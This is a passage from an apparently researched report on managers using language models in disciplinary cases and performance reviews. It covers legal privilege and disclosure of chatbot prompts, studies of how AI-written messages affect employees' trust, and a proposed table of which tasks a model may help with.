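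Those terms can be broad. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York examined Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy for Claude, which allowed Anthropic to collect users' prompts and Claude's answers, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Chats can also be disclosed in a lawsuit unrelated to the user. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) mentions a ruling that OpenAI would probably have to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs in a copyright case.

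Business versions usually have stricter terms. Goodwin (2026) explains that the data generally remains the customer's property, that the provider won't use it to train models for others, and that the customer gets more control over retention and access. Many providers sell both versions of the same tool, so knowing that Pryce used "Copilot" or "ChatGPT" doesn't show which terms apply. A business account may also let the company's own administrators read her chats.

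The strongest British warning comes from the Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). An immigration adviser had used ChatGPT to polish emails to clients and summarise Home Office decision letters. The three judges wrote that putting such documents into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" was "to place this information on the internet in the public domain", which they said breached client confidentiality and waived legal privilege. They named Microsoft Copilot as a closed tool without these risks.

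Taken literally, the warning is wrong, because nobody can find Pryce's notes by searching the web. ChatGPT also isn't open source in the usual sense, and the judges' distinction should depend on the account's terms rather than the brand. Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the ruling. Lewis Silkin, an employment law firm, accepts that an upload doesn't make a document freely available, but thinks a public tool's weak controls could still destroy confidentiality. Whatever a court decides about the public domain, Pryce may also have broken data protection law and her promise to the witness.

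Employees take the same risk when they upload an investigation report to a generative AI tool and ask for arguments against it. In *Hasta la vista, confidentiality*, Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues (2026) cite the Australian privacy regulator's warning that personal information may be impossible to remove once it has been entered into such a tool. They think an employer could discipline the employee for the upload, though this would be harder without a clear AI policy. If Fisk had uploaded a colleague's statement, disciplining her could also look like punishment for complaining about Tully.

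### Whether privilege survives

Legal privilege lets a party withhold certain communications with lawyers, or documents made for litigation, from the other side. Pryce's notes were probably never privileged, because she is a manager carrying out an ordinary investigation without a lawyer, so pasting them into a chatbot would forfeit nothing. The risk of losing privilege is greater if personnel staff paste in an email from the company's solicitor saying that the case against Tully is weak.

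English law is unsettled on whether a document loses privilege when someone puts it into an AI tool. According to Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution*, the immigration case was the first in which an English court or tribunal commented directly on the question. But the judges were considering whether to refer advisers to their regulators, so they didn't have to decide whether any document had lost its privilege. Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless treats the loss of privilege as clear and adds that it can't be reversed. That is a sensible assumption for staff training, but it gives the judges' passing comment too much authority. English law can allow someone to share a privileged document in confidence without losing privilege against everyone else, so a court would probably want to read the AI provider's terms.

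American judges have gone further, and they disagree. Bradley Heppner, a company executive facing fraud charges, used the consumer version of Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He had lawyers, but he did this without their direction and gave them the documents later. Judge Jed Rakoff decided that attorney-client privilege didn't apply, because Claude isn't a lawyer and its privacy policy left Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, and Rakoff thought this made the question of his purpose closer. But because they hadn't told him to use it, the test was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude.

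Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected that argument too, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect their strategy. He left open whether Claude could count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer told the client to use it.

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to give an employee's opponents all the records of her AI use. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case and had used ChatGPT to prepare it. Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons". Sharing a document with a third party can end attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection normally ends only if the document reaches an opponent or is likely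 to. Patti didn't discuss which version of ChatGPT Warner had used.

He also let the company withhold two internal investigation reports, one by a compliance lawyer and one by a compliance investigator, because he had read both and was satisfied that the company produced them in expectation of litigation. An American employer can therefore keep some investigations private, but the case for withholding Pryce's routine inquiry would be much weaker.

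Archie Morgan, a manager suing over his dismissal, also represented himself and used AI. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado held that work-product protection could cover his AI use. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, while Morgan was representing himself. But she required Morgan to name any AI tool into which he had put the company's confidential documents.

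For the rest of the case, she banned both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbade training on the material, restricted disclosure to what the service needed, and guaranteed deletion on request. She acknowledged that this would exclude most free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. In March, a Kansas judge imposed a similar restriction, barring the use of open AI tools on documents exchanged in a lawsuit but allowing closed ones, according to a database kept by Charlotin.

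Two state courts sided with AI users in June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a judge read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations privately and ruled that chats used to prepare for litigation could qualify as work product. The next day, a New York judge blocked a demand for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. According to Jones Walker, she held that using an AI tool does not give up confidentiality or waive work-product protection.

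These rulings would be of little help to a manager who uses a chatbot to decide on or explain a dismissal. Heppner, Warner and the others were preparing for legal proceedings, but employers write dismissal letters as ordinary business, usually before anyone has sued. Whitlock's manager did ask for a letter that would "hold up in court", but if the company argued that he already expected a lawsuit, it would undermine its own claim that the job cut was routine.

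A lawyer's involvement can protect prompts from disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) cites a 2025 California ruling that protected prompts lawyers had written for an investigation. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary disciplinary case wouldn't have the same effect, and an employer that relies on an investigation to justify a dismissal will usually have to produce the report anyway.

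### Whether the other side can get the prompts

British tribunals define a document as anything in which information is recorded. Rhodes and Hornsey think this definition is likely to include prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers, if they are relevant. The tribunal could then compare them with the evidence to test whether the chair genuinely believed Calder was guilty, as the Burchell test requires.

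Getting the material may still take some work. Lewis Silkin expects most parties won't think of prompts as part of ordinary disclosure. Calder would first ask the insurer for them, then apply to the tribunal, which would order disclosure only if it was necessary to decide the case fairly. The tribunal would probably see a bare "Did you use ChatGPT?" as a "fishing expedition". Calder would do better to ask for anything the chair typed into an AI tool, between the hearing and the letter, about whether Calder broke the second-signature rule.

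Much of Lewis Silkin's caution concerns claim forms and witness statements. A tribunal can test those by questioning the witness, so it may not need to know how somebody drafted them. A chair's prompts about guilt are more relevant, because the tribunal has to decide what the chair believed and why. The insurer should also hesitate to demand Calder's own chats, since she could ask for the chair's in return.

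The law firm Morrison Foerster says requests for AI records are not yet widespread in US workplace disputes, and it expects courts to reject broad ones. Its example is a manager who asks a chatbot how to dismiss a pregnant employee without getting sued. The manager might have a lawful reason, but the employee's lawyer could still use the question as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

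Chatbot records have helped to decide one case about dismissed executives. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and might have owed the studio's former shareholders up to $250 million more, depending on results. It then removed the studio's three leaders. Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* describes the chief executive's prompts as key evidence of his real aim. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) adds that Krafton gave several reasons for the dismissals over time, and that the ChatGPT session helped show they were pretexts.

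In March 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against Krafton in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) reports that the judge found Krafton had dismissed three people without the "Cause" their contract required, and that she reinstated the studio's chief executive. The dispute was over the sale of a company, and few employees have such a contract, but a dismissed employee's lawyer could similarly use a manager's prompts as evidence.

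Prompts used to select evidence may matter as much as those used to draft text. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Connecticut judge ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert used for her report, though the order was on hold in June while the group objected. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) described a district judge's ruling that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. Managers don't have the special disclosure duties of expert witnesses, but if Pryce asks a model to pick the relevant messages from a couple of hundred, her prompt also determines which evidence she sees.

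### What a dated prompt can prove

Suppose Innes had tried to dismiss Calder for poor performance, and the company's AI tool and email system held these records:

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| 4 May | Innes types "write reasons to dismiss her for poor performance" and attaches nothing |
| 4 May | The model lists missed deadlines, weak communication and resistance to feedback |
| 6 May | Innes asks a colleague for Calder's claims figures |
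| 11 May | The company invites Calder to a meeting to discuss her performance |
| 15 May | Innes meets Calder and sends the dismissal letter that afternoon, giving the model's three reasons |

The prompt contains a decision but no facts. Innes asked for the figures two days later and heard from Calder after eleven days, and the reasons never changed. Her lawyer would argue that he decided before he looked at the evidence and that the meeting was a formality. Innes could reply that he had watched her work for months and was typing in shorthand. Even if that is true, he would have to explain why the letter relied on deadlines a model had made up.

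A log can also protect an employer. In the payments case, suppose the chair reads all the interviews, holds the hearing, checks Calder's colleagues' records and writes a dated note of the decision before opening the chatbot. In the prompt, the chair states which allegation is proved, cites the payment records and Calder's own answers, explains why dismissal is justified, and tells the model to add no other reasons. If Calder later claims that software decided her case, the insurer can use the note and the log to show the tribunal that the chair had settled on the reasons before using the chatbot and that the dismissal letter matches them.

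The log can't show what the chair was thinking. A manager who knows that others may read it could rehearse the decision with an AI tool on a personal phone before typing a careful prompt at work, so Calder's lawyer would also want to ask about other accounts.

### Keeping records and asking for them

Once an employer expects a claim, it should stop deleting relevant material. LexBlog's *Court Orders Expert to Hand Over AI Prompts* (2026) advises employers to include prompts and chat histories in the notices that tell staff what to preserve. If Innes deletes the May chat after Calder threatens to sue, a tribunal may infer that the chat would have hurt the company's case, and an American court could impose penalties. Automatic deletion can have the same consequences if nobody switches it off, and the company may be unable to preserve a chat in Innes's personal account.

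Under data protection law, however, a British employer shouldn't keep personal information for longer than it needs it, so storing every manager's chats forever isn't safe. The company should keep Pryce's prompts about Fisk with the investigation file for as long as it has a good reason to keep that file, but it may have no good reason to keep a stray copy in a chatbot's history.

Under UK data protection law, Calder can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her without suing. This is normally free and takes up to a month, though a complex request can take up to two months longer. Opinions about her count as personal data, so the request could cover a prompt calling her "slow and not a team player" as well as the model's reply. She doesn't have to show that the material is relevant to a legal claim, so this is easier than disclosure for someone who only suspects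 a manager used AI.

The right has limits. The employer need only make a reasonable and proportionate search, and Calder is entitled to her data, so she may receive extracts instead of whole documents. The employer can withhold privileged legal advice and may have to remove information about other people. If Tully asked for everything Pryce had typed about him, the company would also have to protect the witnesses. But deliberately deleting or altering data to keep it from someone who has asked for it and is entitled to it can be a criminal offence.

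Whitlock has no similar general right in Ohio, although employees of larger businesses in California have one. In Australia, the exemption for employee records means that most private-sector workers can't use privacy law to see their personnel files. To get the prompts, they would usually have to bring a claim first.

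## What AI-written feedback and decisions do to employees' trust

Suppose Calder asks for her data and discovers that a chatbot wrote most of her review. She may trust Innes less. She may also think the review process is unfair, refuse to accept her rating, or decide not to report the next problem she notices. These reactions don't always go together. Calder could distrust Innes and still accept a rating of two because the claims figures support it.

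Researchers often measure one or two of these reactions and call the result "trust", which is partly why some studies find that AI damages trust while others find that employees want more AI. The AI's role also differs between studies. People tend to think less of a manager who has a chatbot write a personal message, but they often think a decision is fairer when software replaces a manager they expect to be biased. Most of the evidence comes from people reacting to imagined situations.

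### Managers who let AI write their messages

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, who study business communication, tested a friendly message. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, they gave 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor, and AI had done anything from light editing to most of the writing. The table combines Dolan's figures for supervisors with those in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

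| Participants who agreed that | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% |
| the supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| the message was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

The 25 per cent figure is for a version that didn't show what the supervisor had typed into the AI tool. About 145 people read each scenario, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

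Most participants still said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for this email, and some of the heavily assisted versions scored slightly higher for effectiveness. Readers can therefore find a message effective and still think badly of its sender. Participants were also more lenient about their own use of AI. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon explains that employees assume they check their own drafts carefully but imagine that a manager doesn't bother to.

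The researchers told participants which parts AI had written, so the study doesn't support the University of Florida's statement that employees "can often detect" AI writing.

An earlier study by the same two researchers had results more favourable to AI. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon asked 887 working adults about AI-generated messages, some with the AI use disclosed and some without. Participants generally liked the messages in every condition. However, the questions were only about the messages, while in the later study the researchers also asked about a supervisor's character.

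AI may help managers who write badly. HR Dive quotes a young professional in the later study who said some senders lack the skill to write an efficient message. Coman and Cardon also cite research showing that writing errors reduce trust in the sender. Mr Wu, who wrote his redundancy email in a second language, might have benefited from a tool that only corrected his grammar. None of these studies tested whether employees understood AI-assisted feedback better or improved their work because of it.

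### Praise, criticism and dismissal

Reactions to a congratulatory email don't reliably predict reactions to bad news. Cardon told USC Marshall that, in his other research, employees judged AI more harshly in performance reviews and messages of sympathy than in routine announcements. The article gives no figures for this.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants then saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a "loading" symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those who saw the ChatGPT disclosure and 2.81 among the rest.

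That gap in trust is a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knew about ChatGPT would trust the director less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63 per cent of the time. With only 94 participants, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the measured one, though a second experiment found the same pattern.

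The participants were watching somebody else lose his job. They answered questions about the director, such as whether they would give him a task critical to them without monitoring him. They weren't asked whether the dismissal was fair, or whether they would have appealed in Mayers's place. Their answers are useful evidence about the colleagues who remain after a dismissal, but can't be used to predict how Calder would react to her own letter.

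Not everyone objects to AI in personnel work. Schilke and Reimann also asked 130 people about an acquaintance in personnel who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six thought something about this was inappropriate, and 54 had no concerns. Some of the critics said the acquaintance was "taking the easy route" or not paying attention to the candidates herself.

None of these studies compared praise, criticism and dismissal using the same questions, so it isn't possible to say which loses the most trust when AI is involved. This is a guess, but criticism may well lose more than praise, because an employee with a low rating has a stronger reason to ask whether her manager thought about it.

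### Owning up and being found out

Schilke and Reimann (2025) had already tested disclosure more widely in *The Transparency Dilemma*, which covers tasks from communications to art and people from supervisors to professors. Disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). The result closest to a performance review is that students' trust fell by 16 per cent when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent.

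Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed the output. This seems to contradict Cardon, who says there is "almost no penalty" for a little editing. But his study with Coman compared light help with heavier help, so it couldn't show whether light help was worse than none.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, which suggest that managers can usually avoid being judged for using AI by not disclosing it. In the first, 647 American adults each read one of four emails, including one in which a colleague gave feedback on a project. Participants thought much less of the sender when they knew a chatbot had written the email. When told nothing about its source, they thought as well of the sender as when they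 knew a person had written it. Even heavy users of AI weren't more suspicious than others.

Only about 160 of those people read the project feedback, and the email had no consequences for them. An employee who receives a final warning may read it much more suspiciously. Molnar says the researchers are now testing whether high stakes make people more alert.

Secrecy has a cost if it fails. Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use than when the user admits it, and called exposure "the worst possible outcome". Ober doesn't say how much further it falls, although the manager's choice depends on that number:

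secrecy costs less trust on average if p < D ÷ E

Here p is the chance of exposure, D is the trust lost by admitting AI use, and E is the trust lost through exposure. If E is twice D, hiding AI use loses less trust on average whenever p is below one-half. Innes could easily think p is that low for an ordinary review. He should be less confident about a dismissal letter that may end up before a tribunal.

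The formula includes only the manager's reputation and leaves out Calder's interest in knowing how he judged her. It also suggests that a voluntary policy is likely to fail, because each manager does better by keeping quiet. Schilke and Reimann warn that even a compulsory policy needs firm enforcement, or honest managers will lose trust and the others won't. Some laws will require notice regardless of what managers prefer.

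How employees find out that AI was used may also matter. *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychologcial Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026) reports preliminary results from 60 participants, who felt more betrayed when other people revealed the AI use than when a system did. That favours an automatic label over letting employees hear it from a colleague, but the sample is very small.

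A one-line notice that AI was used may reduce trust less than a detailed one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of 40 news readers, trust scores on a questionnaire fell only when the notice explained in detail how AI had helped. Readers checked sources more often after either kind of notice. If a notice led Calder to check her review against the claims records, some loss of trust might be worthwhile.

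### When software replaces the manager

Surveys often find that employees expect software to be fairer than their boss. HRM Asia's *For unbiased performance management, employees prefer ‘bots over bosses’* reports an October 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 87 per cent of nearly 3,500 employees thought algorithms "could give fairer feedback than their managers". In an earlier Gartner survey of more than 3,300 employees, 57 per cent thought humans were more biased than AI in decisions about pay.

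The word "could" makes the first statement easy to agree with. Someone may think a well-designed algorithm could be fairer than Innes without wanting her employer's actual software to judge her. HRM Asia's headline says employees "prefer" bots, but neither figure measures preference. The 87 per cent may mostly reflect a low opinion of managers.

*Wakeup Call for HR* (Bersin, 2024) cites a survey of 851 business professionals in which 54 per cent trusted AI more than HR professionals and 27 per cent trusted HR more. Bersin attributes this to a belief that managers are biased and that their reviews and pay decisions will therefore be biased too.

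An experiment reported by the University of New Hampshire (2025) supports that explanation. Participants rated, on a scale up to seven, how much they would trust an evaluation.

| Bias participants expected from a human supervisor | Trust in human evaluation | Trust in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Against them | 2.71 | 4.66 |
| In their favour | 5.08 | 4.43 |

Trust in the AI hardly changed between the two rows, while trust in the human rose by more than two points. Calder thinks Innes resents her, so she would probably choose the software. Tully gets on well with Innes and would probably prefer to keep him.

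*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) covers situations closer to a grievance or a disciplinary case. In six experiments, 2,794 participants imagined, for example, that a colleague had taken credit for their work or that they had caused an accident. They then learned that a human manager or an AI system had decided for or against them. Participants who won thought both the manager and the AI were fair. Those who lost thought the AI was fairer, mainly because they saw it as unemotional, so they were more willing to accept its decision.

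The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that AI can copy human biases. It is therefore a weak reason to use software in dismissals, where a union representative would probably give the same reminder. The researchers also had to exclude 66 of the 243 students in the first experiment, for reasons such as forgetting who had made the decision or what it was.

These participants were judging an AI system that made the decision itself, so the result may not apply when the chair of Calder's hearing decides and then has a chatbot write the letter. Calder could still suspect the chair of bias, and she would have a new reason to think the chair hadn't taken much trouble.

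Employees' acceptance of AI decisions can also be bad for them. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) compared workers rated by human managers with workers rated by an AI system. The AI gave lower ratings and substantially lower pay, but the workers it rated stayed motivated and didn't feel unfairly treated. Workers with human managers objected when a rating fell below their own estimate of their competence, while for those rated by the AI, such a gap had little to do with how fair they thought the rating was.

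An employer may like that result because it saves money and avoids complaints. But an employee who accepts a wrong rating won't appeal, so nobody will correct it. Chao and Choi (2026), writing for managers about their own experiments, tell employers not to use the effect to nudge people into accepting unfair outcomes. They think the main danger is "not rebellion, but resignation".

Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that people saw evaluation by an algorithm as less respectful than evaluation by a person, even after accounting for perceived bias. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five studies in which participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management. Some of these studies used a live manager based on GPT-3, an older model.

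People may also react to an AI manager differently from how they talk about one. The same review describes a field experiment on the task website MTurk that found no significant difference between human and AI management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. In a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. But MTurk workers seldom know their managers, and they have much less to lose than Calder.

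*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) did study employees inside a company, but the tool was a personnel chatbot that answers questions. Some employees believed its answers without checking the source because it was an official tool. One said that colleagues were "trusting AI too much", and another said the company told users that "the risk is on you". Employees soon gave up on the chatbot when its answers were wrong or irrelevant. If Calder likewise trusted an AI-written outcome letter because it came from the company, she might accept a false statement about her right of appeal.

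### Willingness to report misconduct

An employee can distrust her manager and still take a complaint to him. HCM Technology Report's *Conflicting Views on When Employees Trust AI, Managers* compares two older surveys. In one, 64 per cent of workers said they trusted robots more than their managers, while in the other, 67 per cent preferred reporting inappropriate behaviour to their manager over any other channel. The surveys asked different people, so they don't prove that anyone held both views, but answers to a general question about trust can't predict where people will report such behaviour.

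Newer evidence comes from a survey of about 1,090 people in the United States, Canada, Australia, France and Brazil by Case IQ, which sells software for handling reports of misconduct. *AI and Whistleblowing Through the Employee Lens* found that American employees would be more comfortable reporting an incident to a chatbot than to HR, and that nearly seven in ten had no concerns about AI in reporting tools. Even so, 83 per cent thought companies should have to explain how they use AI in these tools. Those with concerns worried that someone could trace a report to them and that the AI would misinterpret it.

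The company's figures may be unreliable. In the Canadian edition, Walker says about 54 per cent of Canadians believe AI can make reporting safer, compared with 77.8 per cent of Americans. The Brazilian edition from Case IQ gives the Canadian figure as 27.1 per cent, half as many, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Each country also had only 210 to 226 respondents.

An older experiment suggests that whether people prefer reporting to a human or a virtual agent depends on the channel. Gao, in *Technology Advancements for Whistleblowing Reporting Platforms*, found that people were more willing to report by phone when a live person answered, because they felt more supported. Online, they were more willing to report to a virtual agent, which they thought was more efficient and gave them more control.

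These studies are about the first report. Fisk's decision to complain again might depend more on what happened to her first complaint. If she learned that a model had summarised her interview and left out the lost work, she might decide that nobody had listened. Her colleagues might hear about it and keep quiet too. A different employee might trust the model more than they trusted Pryce, especially if Pryce were friends with Tully. None of these studies measured either reaction.

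### Whether people will get used to it

Schilke and Reimann's explanation implies that the loss of trust could fade if using AI became routine. They think people first notice that using AI is unusual, and then begin to doubt the manager's effort and sincerity. Their data fit this sequence, but they measured these perceptions without changing each one separately, so they can't show that one caused the next.

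Little evidence so far suggests that the loss of trust will fade. Reimann told Ober that even people who knew AI well and used it often lost trust in users who disclosed using it. Zhu and Molnar repeated their experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and got the same results, although they used different messages and seven months is a short time. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) tested several remedies for a similar effect in creative writing, but the effect persisted. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the effect will fade.

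Cardon expects the opposite problem. As AI writing becomes harder to recognise, he thinks employees will grow suspicious of everything their managers write. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of professionals, gives a reason this could matter even if nobody resents AI. Colleagues normally treat word choice as a sign of attentiveness and distinctive phrasing as a sign of personality, and AI makes both less informative. If everybody at the insurer assumed that a chatbot had written Innes's messages, a warm note from him would no longer offend anyone, but it would also be weaker evidence of his attentiveness.

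### A field trial with real letters

None of these studies followed an employee through a real disciplinary case or investigation. The closest are the warehouse notice and Choi and Chao's imagined disputes. A large employer, or several together, could run a better test without using a model to decide anyone's case.

The employer would first tell all staff that managers may use AI to draft letters. In each disciplinary case, the manager would read the evidence, decide, and write down the reasons. The researchers would randomly choose how to produce the letter only after that. Some managers would write the letter themselves and say so in it. Others would have a model draft it from their reasons and add a one-line label saying so. A third group would use the same kind of draft but explain what the model had done and what the manager had decided. The trial couldn't measure the effect of secrecy,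 because hiding AI use from people in disciplinary cases would be unethical and in some places probably illegal.

Outside researchers would ask each employee separately about trust in the manager and the fairness of the process, once after the letter and again six months later. They would measure acceptance mainly by counting appeals and grievances. The same design would work for performance reviews, with praise and criticism analysed separately.

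The trial would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of trust as large as the one in the warehouse experiment. If 20 per cent of employees normally appeal, detecting a fall to 15 per cent would take about 900 cases in each group, and more if managers differ a lot. Few employers have that many disciplinary cases, so several would probably have to pool theirs.

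Researchers would need to test separately how AI affects employees' reporting of misconduct, comparing whole workplaces because employees talk to each other. Some workplaces would use AI to summarise investigation interviews and tell staff about it, while others wouldn't use it. A year later, researchers would anonymously survey employees about whether they had seen misconduct and whether they had reported it. Counting reports alone could mislead, since a rise might mean either more confidence or more harassment.

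An independent panel should also re-examine a sample of the disciplinary decisions without knowing whether AI drafted the letters. If appeals fell only for decisions the panel agreed with, the AI-drafted letters might have explained sound decisions better. If appeals fell just as much for decisions the panel thought were wrong, employees would be accepting mistakes they could have challenged.

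## What a safe deployment would require

An employer that wants to use a language model in a disciplinary case has no official procedure to follow yet. In Britain, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Trethowans' *Employment Alert*. Six months later, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising by the Commissioner's office (ICO), still listed the office's guidance on the subject as forthcoming. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Acas expects its new disciplinary Code to take effect in 2027. For now, employers have to write their own rules using general guidance, lawyers' advice and the experiments on human review.

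### Which tasks to allow

A reasonable starting point would be:

| Task | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an investigation, inviting people to meetings, correcting grammar | Allowed | Approved tool; no more personal data than the task needs |
| Transcribing interviews | Allowed with checks | Investigator and witness correct the transcript |
| Building a timeline or summarising evidence | Allowed with checks | Every statement links to its source, which the decision-maker still reads |
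| Suggesting interview questions | Allowed with checks | Investigator sets the scope first |
| Finding examples of someone's work for a review | Allowed with checks | Employee can correct them and add others |
| Drafting a review or an outcome letter | Allowed with checks | Manager has already recorded the rating or findings |
| Judging whether a witness is credible | Not allowed | – |
| Deciding whether an allegation is true | Not allowed | – |
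| Choosing a rating or a sanction | Not allowed | – |

In *Using AI in Australian Public Sector workplace investigations*, its advice for government agencies, the firm Lander & Rogers accepts AI for planning, interview records, chronologies and first drafts of procedural letters, but leaves the investigator to assess credibility, weigh the evidence and make the findings.

People who want models to do more would relax the last three rows. *AI in HR Investigations*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, describes AI that draws conclusions, recommends action and drafts a proposed outcome letter, with a person overseeing it. Rhodes and Hornsey would be stricter than the table, because their rule of deciding first would stop the chair of Calder's hearing from starting with an AI summary. Unions might accept most of the table but would want it written into law or a collective agreement.

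The bans rest more on law and accountability than on measured accuracy. Researchers haven't shown that a model judges workplace misconduct worse than a manager does, but the Burchell test requires a person's belief, and Calder can question a manager about that belief. The ban on letting a model choose ratings has the weakest support, given Rilke and Sliwka's results with objective figures. An employer with such figures could instead publish a formula and ask Innes to explain any rating that departs from it.

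### Choosing a tool and limiting the data

Calder's insurer should approve one tool, under a business contract that stops the provider from training on its data, and forbid managers to use any other for personnel work. This would address most of the risk from personal accounts, but a manager could still ignore the rule.

A closed tool can still expose information inside the company. Howard Kennedy warns that IT administrators may be able to read what people enter, and that this matters because English courts take a strict view of privilege. The simplest precaution is to keep lawyers' advice out of the tool.

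The investigator should upload the payment records, the signature rule and the interviews, and leave out Calder's sick notes, her pay and her March review. Leaving out the review protects her privacy and keeps Innes's opinion of her out of the summary. Replacing names with codes such as "Handler A" would also help with privacy, but it would probably do little to reduce bias, because recent models seldom treat people differently by name alone.

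The ICO's draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), uses summarising a meeting with generative AI as an example of something that usually falls outside the rules on automated decisions. But a disciplinary hearing matters much more than most meetings, so the insurer would be wise to write a data protection impact assessment anyway, setting out the risks to employees and what it will do about them.

### From the complaint to the evidence

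Before opening the tool in Calder's payments case, the investigator writes down the allegation, the rule and the records that might clear Calder, including her colleagues' payments over the same months. This guards against a model that adopts the accuser's framing. The evidence that models do this comes mostly from personal disputes, but the precaution takes only ten minutes, so it is worth taking even on limited evidence.

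Software then transcribes the interviews. HRPA, a Canadian body for personnel professionals, says that even a 99 per cent accurate transcript of a three-hour interview could contain hundreds of mistakes. At 150 words a minute, the interview would run to 27,000 words. About 270 would be wrong, and one of those errors could turn a "yes" into a "no". The investigator should correct the transcript against the recording and then send it to the witness, as Lander & Rogers recommend in most cases. The original wording should stay visible beside each correction, because a witness who regrets an answer may try to change it. It is not known how many errors witnesses notice.

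Someone could also use AI to fake evidence. Suppose a colleague supplies a screenshot in which Calder jokes about skipping signatures. HRPA advises showing such material to the other side, who may be able to say it isn't genuine. The investigator should also get the original message from the company's system, which is better evidence than anyone's opinion of a screenshot.

SHRM, whose article promotes a vendor it backs, wants every statement in the summary to link to a document, page number or time stamp. Links save time, but what they show the chair matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI-generated answers about three science articles. The researchers had arranged for about 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong. Some participants had the full article, others had three paragraphs picked out by an ordinary keyword search, and others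 had an explanation written by a model.

People given the paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. People given the model's explanation were also fast but missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might lead people to miss fewer errors. For complicated answers, the researchers suggest that the full article may still be better.

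Highlighting has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts behind an answer cut checking time by nearly a quarter, but it also made people more likely to accept the answer. It seems safer to highlight the statements that look doubtful. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested this on 12 people, using fictional company documents and answers with planted errors:

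| What the reader saw | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| The same colours, with explanations | 86.9% |

Participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful, although the explanations produced no measurable gain. An insurer choosing a tool should therefore test how many errors its staff catch, not just ask which screen they like. The software that chose the highlights labelled 96.5 per cent of the sentences correctly, and less reliable software would help less. In a small follow-up, people did worse when the researchers deliberately swapped the labels.

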